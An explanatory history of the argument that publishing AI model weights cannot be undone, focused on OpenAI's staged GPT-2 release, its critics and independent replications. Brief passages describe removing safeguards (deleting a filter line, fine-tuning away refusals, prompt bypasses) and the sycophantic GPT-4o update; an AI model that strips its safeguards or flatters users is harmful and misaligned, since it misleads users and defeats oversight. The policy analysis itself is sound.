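# Origins of the argument that releasing model weights cannot be undone, 2019–2023

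## What does it mean to say that a release of model weights cannot be undone?

A developer that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own computers and let people use it from there, or it can publish the model as a file for anyone to download. Publishing cannot be reversed, because copies spread to machines outside the developer's control and keep working whatever the developer later learns about the model. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers, companies and governments argued that the decision to publish therefore deserves a stricter test than other decisions about sharing AI. Hardly anyone disputes that publishing is irreversible, but people disagree about how much follows from that, and the answer depends partly on what "cannot be undone" means.

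### What the weights are

The developer mainly publishes the model's weights. A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic steps, and the weights are the learned numbers in those steps. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. In the *Glossary* for its July 2024 report on openly available models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the model's output.

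Producing these numbers is expensive and copying them is cheap. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the weights of two models in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train, which would be about 240 years on a single chip. The finished file takes up 60.8 gibibytes, less than many laptops can store, and one 80-gigabyte graphics processor can run the model. The proportions were similar in 2023. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many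 tasks.)

Besides weights, developers also publish training code, datasets and papers describing their models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treated these separately from the model itself because they serve mainly to analyse its risks or to train another model of similar ability. Anyone who has them but not the weights must still do the training, which few organisations could afford at the frontier in 2023. Having the weights makes that training unnecessary. Seger and colleagues explain that the weights are enough to use the model once they come with its architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure) and some inference code (the code that runs it), which a competent programmer can write without the developer's version. The holder also needs hardware and some skill, which are real limits for the largest models, but doesn't need an account with the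 developer or its permission.

A paper is as hard to recall as a set of weights, so publication in general is irreversible. Weights differ from papers in that someone who has a copy needs little further work to use the model's abilities.

The same independence extends to safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A filter is ordinary code, and Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line was enough to remove the one supplied with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, has many legitimate uses, such as adapting a model to a language its developer neglected, but it can also remove trained refusals. NTIA's *Background* chapter mentions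 that users have also bypassed the safeguards of models that stay with the developer, either through prompts or through a fine-tuning service. The developer of such a model, though, can inspect the training data that a customer submits and can close the account.

### One flaw under two kinds of access

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. People send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other programs) and get back only the outputs. Weight release means putting the weights where anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels from fully closed to fully open, but for irreversibility the distinction that matters is whether people can only use the model or can also get a copy of its weights.

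Suppose that a month after launch the developer discovers a serious flaw: a certain phrasing reliably defeats the safeguards, and people are using it to write malicious software. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contains a list of the levers that a hosting developer can pull, from monitoring to shutting the model down, and each of them is lost for a downloaded copy. Applied to the flaw, the difference looks like this:

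| The developer wants to | Hosted access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| find out who is exploiting the flaw | It can search its own records | It has only indirect signs, such as modified versions that people post publicly |
| block the phrasing | It can add a filter for everyone at once | It can publish a filter, which each holder may ignore |
| repair the model | It can swap in a corrected version | It can publish a corrected version; the old one still works |
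| cut off one abuser | It can suspend the account | It has no means of doing so |
| keep new people from getting the flawed model | It can close registration | It can ask hosting sites to remove the files; others may upload them again |
| end all use | It can switch the model off | It has no means of doing so |

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday, the company could see that the new version flattered users and fed their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for all users, which took around 24 hours.

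Microsoft had a different experience with VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long recordings of several speakers. The project log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) gives 25 August 2025 as the release date. The entry for 5 September reports that people had used the model in ways at odds with its stated purpose and that the code had been removed. By then a volunteer had made copies. A notice of 4 September on PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, offers a backup of the code and mentions backups of the models on Hugging Face, the site from which Microsoft had just deleted one of them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM 2, a language model, on the day of its release because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and posted it again.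 Neither withdrawal involved a known catastrophe, and OpenAI's flaw was not the same as Microsoft's problem, so the cases can be compared only on how far each company's correction could reach, and not on how dangerous the models were.

### Three claims in one word

"Irreversible" bundles together three statements about the developer's position, and some are firmer than others.

The firmest claim is that the developer cannot recall the copies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, grant that a developer can stop further downloads if the sites that distribute the model cooperate, but existing copies are beyond its reach and their owners can pass them on. Some developers use channels with no central point of control from the start. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a network in which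 users fetch files from one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats takedowns as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though not to motivated ones. NTIA expects legal requests to have more effect on very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, than on small models that people can run on their own computers.

Developers also cannot force a correction on people who use published weights. A phone app may update itself overnight even though it sits on its owner's device, but nothing requires a downloaded copy of the weights to be updated. Seger and colleagues add that ordinary software patches mostly benefit the person who installs them, whereas a safety patch for an AI model often removes something the model could do, so the users who most want that ability have the most reason to refuse the patch. Changing the licence terms helps only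 slightly. New terms can in principle govern researchers and law-abiding companies, according to *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a 2024 paper, but other users can keep the old file.

Kapoor and colleagues list the developer's inability to monitor or stop what people do with a model separately from the inability to recall copies. They are right to separate the two, because the first has more exceptions. A downloaded model may run on a personal computer, on rented general-purpose servers, or with a company that specializes in hosting such models. A specialized host knows which models its customers use and may agree to monitor them. Developers can also embed signals in a model, either a watermark in its output or a fingerprint that identifies modified versions. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), both are harder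 to sustain in published weights than behind an API, and monitoring after release remains underdeveloped. The developer therefore cannot see most of what people do with the model.

A release can be irreversible without the harm being permanent. A model that nobody can recall may do no harm, or harm that fades as defences improve. Hosted models can also do lasting damage: OpenAI's rollback restored the old GPT-4o, but it could not reverse decisions users had made that weekend on the flattering version's advice. Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to release at first may become safe to release once society is more resilient. When they write that there is "no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize", they mean that the model cannot be recalled. Whether anyone can repair the harm depends on what the model makes possible and on who is ready to respond, and an argument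 for restricting release has to establish both separately.

### A lopsided pair of options

A developer can withhold a model's weights and release them later, but it cannot take them back after release. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and published it nine months later, after releasing smaller versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) calls this procedure staged release. If OpenAI had published every version in February and changed its mind in November, it could have deleted its own copy but done little about the copies others had downloaded. Economists would say that waiting preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

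This describes the developer's options but does not by itself show that release is wrong. Withholding a model also deprives people who would have put it to good use in the meantime. And some users want a model that its developer cannot withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists need lasting access to a particular model if others are to reproduce their results, and that companies with closed models regularly retire them.

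Both sides of the policy debate agree that a release cannot be undone, but they disagree about how much risk it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Seger and colleagues call release "irreversible" and conclude that developers should keep the weights of some future models private, at least initially. Kapoor and colleagues also call it "irreversible", but they list the inability to withdraw access among five properties that bring benefits as well as risks, and they find the research too thin to say how large the added risk is.

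### Why the texts say "open-source"

Most documents of the period speak of "open-sourcing" a model where "weight release" would be more exact. The habit goes back at least to the dispute over GPT-2, when The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* described OpenAI as choosing not to make the model open-source. In software, the term means that anyone may use, change and pass on the program for any purpose. When Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which defends that meaning, objected. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* points to licence terms that restrict commercial use for some users and forbid certain purposes. OSI later added, in an explanation of open weights, that outsiders cannot retrace how a developer made a model if they have the weights but lack the training code and information about the data.

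Seger and colleagues knew of the objection but kept the word "open-source" because they were following common usage and were interested in whether the public could get hold of a model, whatever its licence. They reasoned that someone who intends serious harm will not worry about breaching a licence. This is sound for the question of irreversibility, since no licence can bring a copy back. But "open-source" also suggests that published models will improve as open software has, with outsiders finding faults and fixes spreading quickly. Seger and colleagues devote much of their paper to arguing against that expectation. The term "weight release" avoids suggesting it. In the 2023 texts, "open-source" usually means only that a model's weights were released.

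### The main documents, by date

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announces GPT-2 and explains why the company is not publishing the full model.
- August and November 2019: Solaiman and colleagues report on the staged release, in two versions.
- 2022: Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* gives a name to arrangements that let people use a model while limiting what they can do with it.
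- February 2023: Solaiman sets out six levels of access to generative AI systems.
- July 2023: Markus Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- September 2023: Seger and colleagues publish their paper on open-sourcing.
- 30 October 2023: the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) orders a government report on models with widely available weights. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
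- February 2024: Kapoor and colleagues answer with their framework for measuring the risk that a release adds.
- July 2024: NTIA delivers the report that the executive order had called for.

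## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and did it argue from irreversibility?

The OpenAI staff who decided what to do with GPT-2 had earlier thinking to draw on. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Two texts from 2018 dealt with AI research specifically. Shevlane quotes their passages on publishing in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of academics and OpenAI staff, observed that outsiders often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. It predicted that limiting the spread of a finding "would likely be difficult to achieve", and asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some results. OpenAI's Charter, a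 short statement of principles, predicted that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". These passages are about how easily findings spread. They do not add that a publication cannot be taken back, though anyone who accepted the first point would probably have accepted the second.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a few opening lines, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on topics well covered in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical ones. The model came in four sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters.

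On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, along with the smallest of the model's four versions and code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The announcement lists four malicious uses that concerned the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People were already doing all of this without GPT-2, but OpenAI worried that text generators would make it cheaper.

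OpenAI cited biotechnology and computer security as precedents, because researchers in both fields had long debated how to publish work with clear potential for misuse. It called its own decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a program's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once the maker has had time to fix it. The comparison fits GPT-2 poorly in one respect. Software usually has an owner who can fix a flaw, after which publication does much less damage. Nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe fake articles in the same way, so it was unclear what would have to happen before the full model was fit to publish. OpenAI set no such condition in February and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

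The company also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It argued that holding back would mean fewer organisations could do this at first and would give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

Shevlane's interviews from 2019 to 2021 reveal motives that were only implied in the announcement. A senior OpenAI employee whom he calls Cameron recalled that when he described GPT-2 as "deep fakes for text", people told him OpenAI should not release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May with the model and sent samples to colleagues, who were alarmed. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and described writing realistic long articles as one of its exciting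 applications. Cameron expected Google to say little about the dangers, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

He also described the decision as partly symbolic: "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" He thought progress was fast and that labs that had not begun to change their publishing habits would be unready when caution really mattered. This motive would apply even if GPT-2 were harmless, so the absence of a disaster afterwards does not settle whether the decision was a good one.

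### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update to its announcement in May 2019, together with a second mechanism, the sharing of larger versions with selected research partners. (The company first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later restated them.)

| Date | Version | Grounds that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
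| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with a much smaller model while the company held back the riskier ones |
| May 2019 | 355 million | The risk of misuse was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August 2019 | 774 million | People had found good uses for the smaller versions, there was little sign of misuse, and partners had begun to study the risks |
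| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | The text was only slightly more credible than that of the previous version, there was still no strong evidence of misuse, and release would help research on detection |

OpenAI's reasoning for the August release is the hardest to follow. Its announcement reported that people found GPT-2's text convincing, which made the company "generally more cautious about releasing language models", and that detecting such text was a difficult research problem. Both findings were reasons against the release. In the accompanying report, Solaiman and colleagues support the release by citing the lack of visible misuse and useful applications such as code completion and grammar correction. They do not say how credible the text or how widespread the misuse would have had to be for OpenAI to stop, and they admit that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult.

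By November other groups had published models of similar size, and Cameron told Shevlane that this contributed to the final decision. OpenAI gave another reason, that it was continuing with "our original staged release plan" so that later developers would have a complete test case. The plan was less fixed than this suggests, since the February announcement contained no schedule. In August the company said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its mind about the largest one.

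### What the company learned between steps

OpenAI's case for the later releases rested on four bodies of evidence, of very different strength.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her colleague Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, a person picked the best of the model's articles, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up in October 2019, Kreps and McCain tested stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it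 was. The average combined score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model.

OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two figures as a reason to publish the full model. The gap was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents, and the full model's best stories did better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next smaller version. The survey also covered only one news story. OpenAI was also comparing the full model with a version it had already released in August, and the larger of the two increases had come with that version. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one without any single increase looking large.

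Tests of automatic detection were less encouraging. In May, OpenAI published a large collection of texts from all four versions of GPT-2, which let outsiders work on detectors without the weights. Its own simple classifier, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, separated GPT-2's unrestricted output from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector that OpenAI published in November reached about 95% on the largest version. In August, the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy.

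That difference matters more than it may seem, because people write most of the posts on a website. Suppose a site has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 950 of the machine-written posts but also flags 4,950 human ones, so people wrote about five out of six flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 999 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 99 human ones.

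Fine-tuning made detection even harder. In earlier tests by OpenAI's researchers, detection accuracy fell to 76% after they trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to evade detection, which weakens the claim that publishing the weights would help detection by giving researchers a model to study.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. They trained separate copies on white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, and Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. They had each copy complete the same sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, and collected about 50 texts per ideology. There is no accepted measure of ideology in a text, so the team relied on keywords and topic clusters. The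 generated texts mostly kept to the vocabulary and positions of their sources, although one right-wing text attacked Christianity for a few lines. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, detected far fewer of these texts than of GPT-2's ordinary output. But it almost never misclassified human writing as machine-written, so the Middlebury team thought that even a few flagged texts from one network of accounts would justify suspicion. The work showed that a group with some skill could build a propaganda generator, but the team had not tested whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

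OpenAI weighed these warnings against what it had seen people do. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February and which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the staff found no sign that anyone was writing code to carry out such plans.

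This is decent evidence about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about states and well-organised criminal groups, which seldom discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought such groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and acknowledged that OpenAI could not rule out work it could not see. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI had not yet published the full model, so its monitoring covered only what people did with the smaller versions.

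### An argument from time

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, it cited uncertainty about the risks and the need for time to discuss them. In November, Solaiman and colleagues again cited the need for time, so that OpenAI could study each version, other researchers could prepare countermeasures, and the public could become more suspicious of what it reads. The claim that a release cannot be undone does not appear in OpenAI's announcements of February, August and November 2019, or in the November report or its appendices, although with hindsight GPT-2 looks like the first case of a developer holding back weights because release is final.

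Two passages in the report come close to the idea that a release cannot be undone. In one, Solaiman and colleagues say they wanted to prevent "premature publication" and warn that every additional partner makes a leak more likely. The worry makes most sense if a leak is hard to repair, but they don't say so. In the other, they write that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released its smallest version, so motivated people could replicate the rest. In this second passage, the disclosure that nobody could take back was OpenAI's own earlier one, and it was a reason to release more.

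Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, came closer to the irreversibility argument on the day of the announcement. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he listed features of AI about which people could be reasonably confident, including that "once you've trained the system, it's easy to produce copies of it". He said that this had implications for how to release a model, "like our decision today", but did not spell them out and went straight on to the speed at which GPT-2 could produce text. Easy copying is a main reason why a developer cannot recall a model, but it is also why models spread quickly and why a thief needs to succeed only once. The remark shows that Brundage had an important premise of the argument in mind, but not that OpenAI drew the conclusion.

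One of Shevlane's interviewees outside OpenAI did argue from irreversibility. A doctoral student at Berkeley, whom Shevlane calls Alexis, defended open release as a way for the whole field to find out what a model can do. But he added that once researchers have established that people can misuse the model, "it's too late".

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 fits the irreversibility argument better than its written explanations do. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not give irreversibility as a reason, but staged release makes most sense if each step is final. A developer that could recall its weights would do better to publish every version at once, watch what happened and withdraw the model if things went badly. It would learn about the full model directly, and users would not have to wait nine months for it.

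An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a developer can withdraw a model. Suppose that, over the next two years, a model has a 90% chance of doing one unit of net good per month and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of net harm per month, and that one month of public use reveals which. Publishing at once would have an expected value of 19.6 units if the developer could then withdraw the model, and minus 26.4 if it could not. Waiting nine months, learning the answer from smaller versions and publishing only if the answer is good would have an expected value of 13.5 in both cases. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the developer cannot withdraw the model. The calculation assumes that smaller versions reveal the answer and that nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, and OpenAI could count on neither in 2019.

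OpenAI's plans for dealing with misuse also suggest that it saw public release as irreversible. In August it wrote that misuse of the 774-million version might change its course, by which it meant holding back the next version. It did not suggest that it could withdraw the one already in circulation. The licence for the public models merely asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly, and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce it. OpenAI kept far more control over the access it gave a few research partners while it decided whether to release the model to everyone. Partners could not pass the model on, and they had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so OpenAI could end a partner's access, which it could not do after a public release. Some partners used the larger models only through an interface.

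Staged release would have had other uses even if weights could be recalled. People need time to build detectors and learn to distrust what they read, and a lab that wants to change publishing norms needs to set a first example. Irreversibility best explains why OpenAI released smaller models before larger ones and paused in between, but the company could have chosen the same schedule without thinking about irreversibility.

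### The quarrel over the lesson

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on the decision in June 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can correctly predict what will happen but still have little chance of predicting when. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

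Clark's lesson was mostly about government. He had come to distrust policies built around one confident forecast, including proposals that would make it harder to deploy large open-source models. He argued that states rarely give back powers once they have them, so people should be slow to grant them. This is an argument from irreversibility, but it concerns regulation rather than the release of models. He still stood by one recommendation from the February 2019 announcement, that governments should track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Two issues later, in *Import AI 377*, he cited the essay as an example of being publicly unsure about policy.

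OpenAI gave its own explanation for its caution over GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company said it had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, a lab could prepare only by practising, which meant treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". By 2025 OpenAI expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one.

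Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, rejected this account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that the company had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He wrote that no part of it rested on the idea of a sudden jump. He was more troubled that OpenAI's version seemed to him to set up a burden of proof under which people with concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and the company otherwise keeps shipping. The blogger thezvi raised a similar worry in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that because AI is improving exponentially, a developer that responds only to the effects it can already observe will respond too late.

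The evidence from 2019 favours Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement was about fake news and spam, and in that day's interview Brundage said that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". OpenAI is right that the decision was partly practice, as Cameron told Shevlane years before the dispute. But Cameron's reason for practising was that progress was already rapid and would continue, which does not require a sudden jump.

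Brundage's comparison with iterative deployment leaves out a difference in what OpenAI could correct after release. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI mostly deployed its models as hosted services, which it could still correct, as it did with GPT-4o. In 2019, it could apply what it learned at each step only to the versions it had not yet released.

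## What did critics and replications of GPT-2 show about keeping weights back?

OpenAI's staged release could work only as long as nobody else published an equivalent model. Within days of the February 2019 announcement, critics predicted that others could rebuild GPT-2, and by late August two students had done so and published their version online. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later found that opinion that year had split by profession. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and damaging their tradition of openness. People working on AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

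### The case for publishing

Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, argued that withholding GPT-2 hurt students and academics with the fewest resources but did little to stop malicious groups, because they could reproduce the model from OpenAI's own paper and blog post. She was speaking in a panel discussion that VentureBeat covered the week after the announcement. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, also on the panel, said they were not confident enough that good uses would outweigh bad ones, and that the company was considering giving access to vetted researchers. OpenAI later signed up four institutions, which helped with the study of risks but didn't help most of the students Anandkumar was concerned about.

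The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated how much it would cost to reproduce the model. Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor for a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed that it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A group could instead buy eight processors and train the model over ten months for about $20,000.

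On these figures, withholding the model would give everyone else at least a couple of months to prepare. Howard welcomed that, since he didn't want AI researchers to spring new threats on the public. But withholding it would also shut out anyone who could not spend about $100,000, and the attacker he feared most, a foreign government trying to swing an election, could easily afford that. The only practical defence he could see was for large numbers of people to use the same tools to spot and answer disinformation. He set out the case for release because he thought it had received little careful attention, though his own verdict was "Frankly, I don't know."

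OpenAI came to accept part of this. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills and resources. That is a reasonable aim, because a free download makes the most difference to people who could not train a model themselves. It does not answer Howard's point about defenders, although defenders did have OpenAI's published samples to work with.

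In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang opposed withholding the model on different grounds. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his rivals from photographs because few people at the time knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave high-school students the same ability and did relatively little damage, because everyone knew about it. Zhang expected generated text to follow the same course. He also argued that an open model would make more people aware of the danger than a research blog could, because artists and hobbyists would build things with it.

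But a public demonstration can give much of that warning without releasing the weights, and widespread doubt does harm too. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, observe that once people know recordings can be faked, wrongdoers can dismiss genuine evidence. They cite allegations of fakery that helped to exonerate a Malaysian cabinet minister and to justify a coup in Gabon. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was such a case.

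The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model but took no position on whether it should have. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model, and it had published a list of possible harms without a proper risk assessment. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, which independent researchers could not check. The EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics full access. It also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, because OpenAI had given no date for publication.

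OpenAI later addressed some of this through partnerships and releases, but the EFF's criticism of the missing assessment was fair. Connor Leahy, a student, spoke with OpenAI's staff that June and found that they had discussed the dangers far more thoroughly than their announcement suggested.

None of these critics disputed that a published model stays published. Howard, Anandkumar and the EFF expected capable attackers to get an equivalent model anyway. If they were right, releasing GPT-2 would only make misuse happen sooner. How much sooner depended on how hard the model was to copy.

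### Who copied GPT-2

Grover, the first comparable model, appeared in late May 2019 and could both write and detect fake news. Users supplied details such as a headline and a web address, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, believed that withholding such models was the greater danger, because researchers who could not study them would have no defense when an adversary built one. But he knew that some colleagues disagreed, so he kept the largest generator off the public site and sent it to researchers who asked by email, vetting them by searching for their names on Google. The team put its smaller generators, detectors and training code online, whereas OpenAI had not published training code for GPT-2.

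On 6 June, Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had trained a model of GPT-2's full size and would publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had spent about 200 hours and between 600 and 800 euros on it. Google had provided most of the computing power for free through a programme for researchers. Leahy had already published a smaller model, though still one slightly larger than any OpenAI had released by then.

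Jack Clark of OpenAI and two of GPT-2's creators talked with him for about an hour. They told him more about disinformation than the company had published, but he still leaned towards release. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris thought publishing this particular model would do little harm, but he worried that it would weaken a habit of caution the field would need when it built much more powerful systems.

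On 13 June, Leahy announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private. He wrote that someone would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then, including the freedom to delay a release without being ridiculed. None of these reasons depends on release being final, because releasing the model would have broken the norm even if Leahy could have withdrawn the model the next day.

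He came closest to discussing whether a release can be undone in a short note, *Addendum* (2019), where he also reported that his copy had failed. On three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, its error scores were between two and thirteen times as high as GPT-2's, and he doubted that it was as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. (Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless list him among those who replicated GPT-2.) But he warned that the model might serve as a "shortcut" for others, who could save a good deal of computation by starting from it. He did not say that he could never get the weights back.

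Several companies also waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face said in May that it would not publish a larger model before OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs followed the same schedule, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the full model, none of which had published it. Solaiman and colleagues report that they were largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, so OpenAI did not know how long others would hold back their models.

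On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, describe it as the work of two master's students with no experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's training code to GPT-2's method. Following OpenAI's published procedure, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. They removed Wikipedia articles, near-duplicates, very short documents and text in languages other than English. Google donated the computing time for training, worth about $50,000. The replica predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests.

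The $50,000 covers a single training run. The students trained ten models, using about $500,000 worth of donated time, although the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone who skipped the experiments and was willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

Gokaslan and Cohen published the model partly to show how easily others could build one. They also argued that defenders needed large language models because these were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's August report strengthened their case. It had found that the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, could write fake news roughly as well as the full model. Their project also shows the limits of the Grover team's caution. That team had held back its own largest model, but its code helped the two students publish an equivalent of OpenAI's.

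In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose a style, such as that of a conspiracy-theory forum. Salesforce asked people not to use it to promote violence or hate, but conceded that the request had no legal force. Grover's developers published their largest generator the same month, arguing that several comparable models were already available.

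### What the delay was worth

Nobody published a model of similar ability until just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. Howard's figures had been about right. The delay came partly from the cost of training and partly from groups that could have published earlier but chose not to, neither of which OpenAI controlled. Google worked against the delay, intentionally or not, by giving computing time to Leahy and the Brown students. Gokaslan's explanation was that Google's chips were at first the easiest to train such models on, and papers about the results advertised the chips.

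The GPT-2 episode showed that withholding weights does not fully preserve a developer's options. A release cannot be undone, but others can also defeat a decision to withhold by training and releasing an equivalent model. OpenAI could decide when to publish its own weights, but not when the public would get a model like GPT-2, which is what mattered for misuse.

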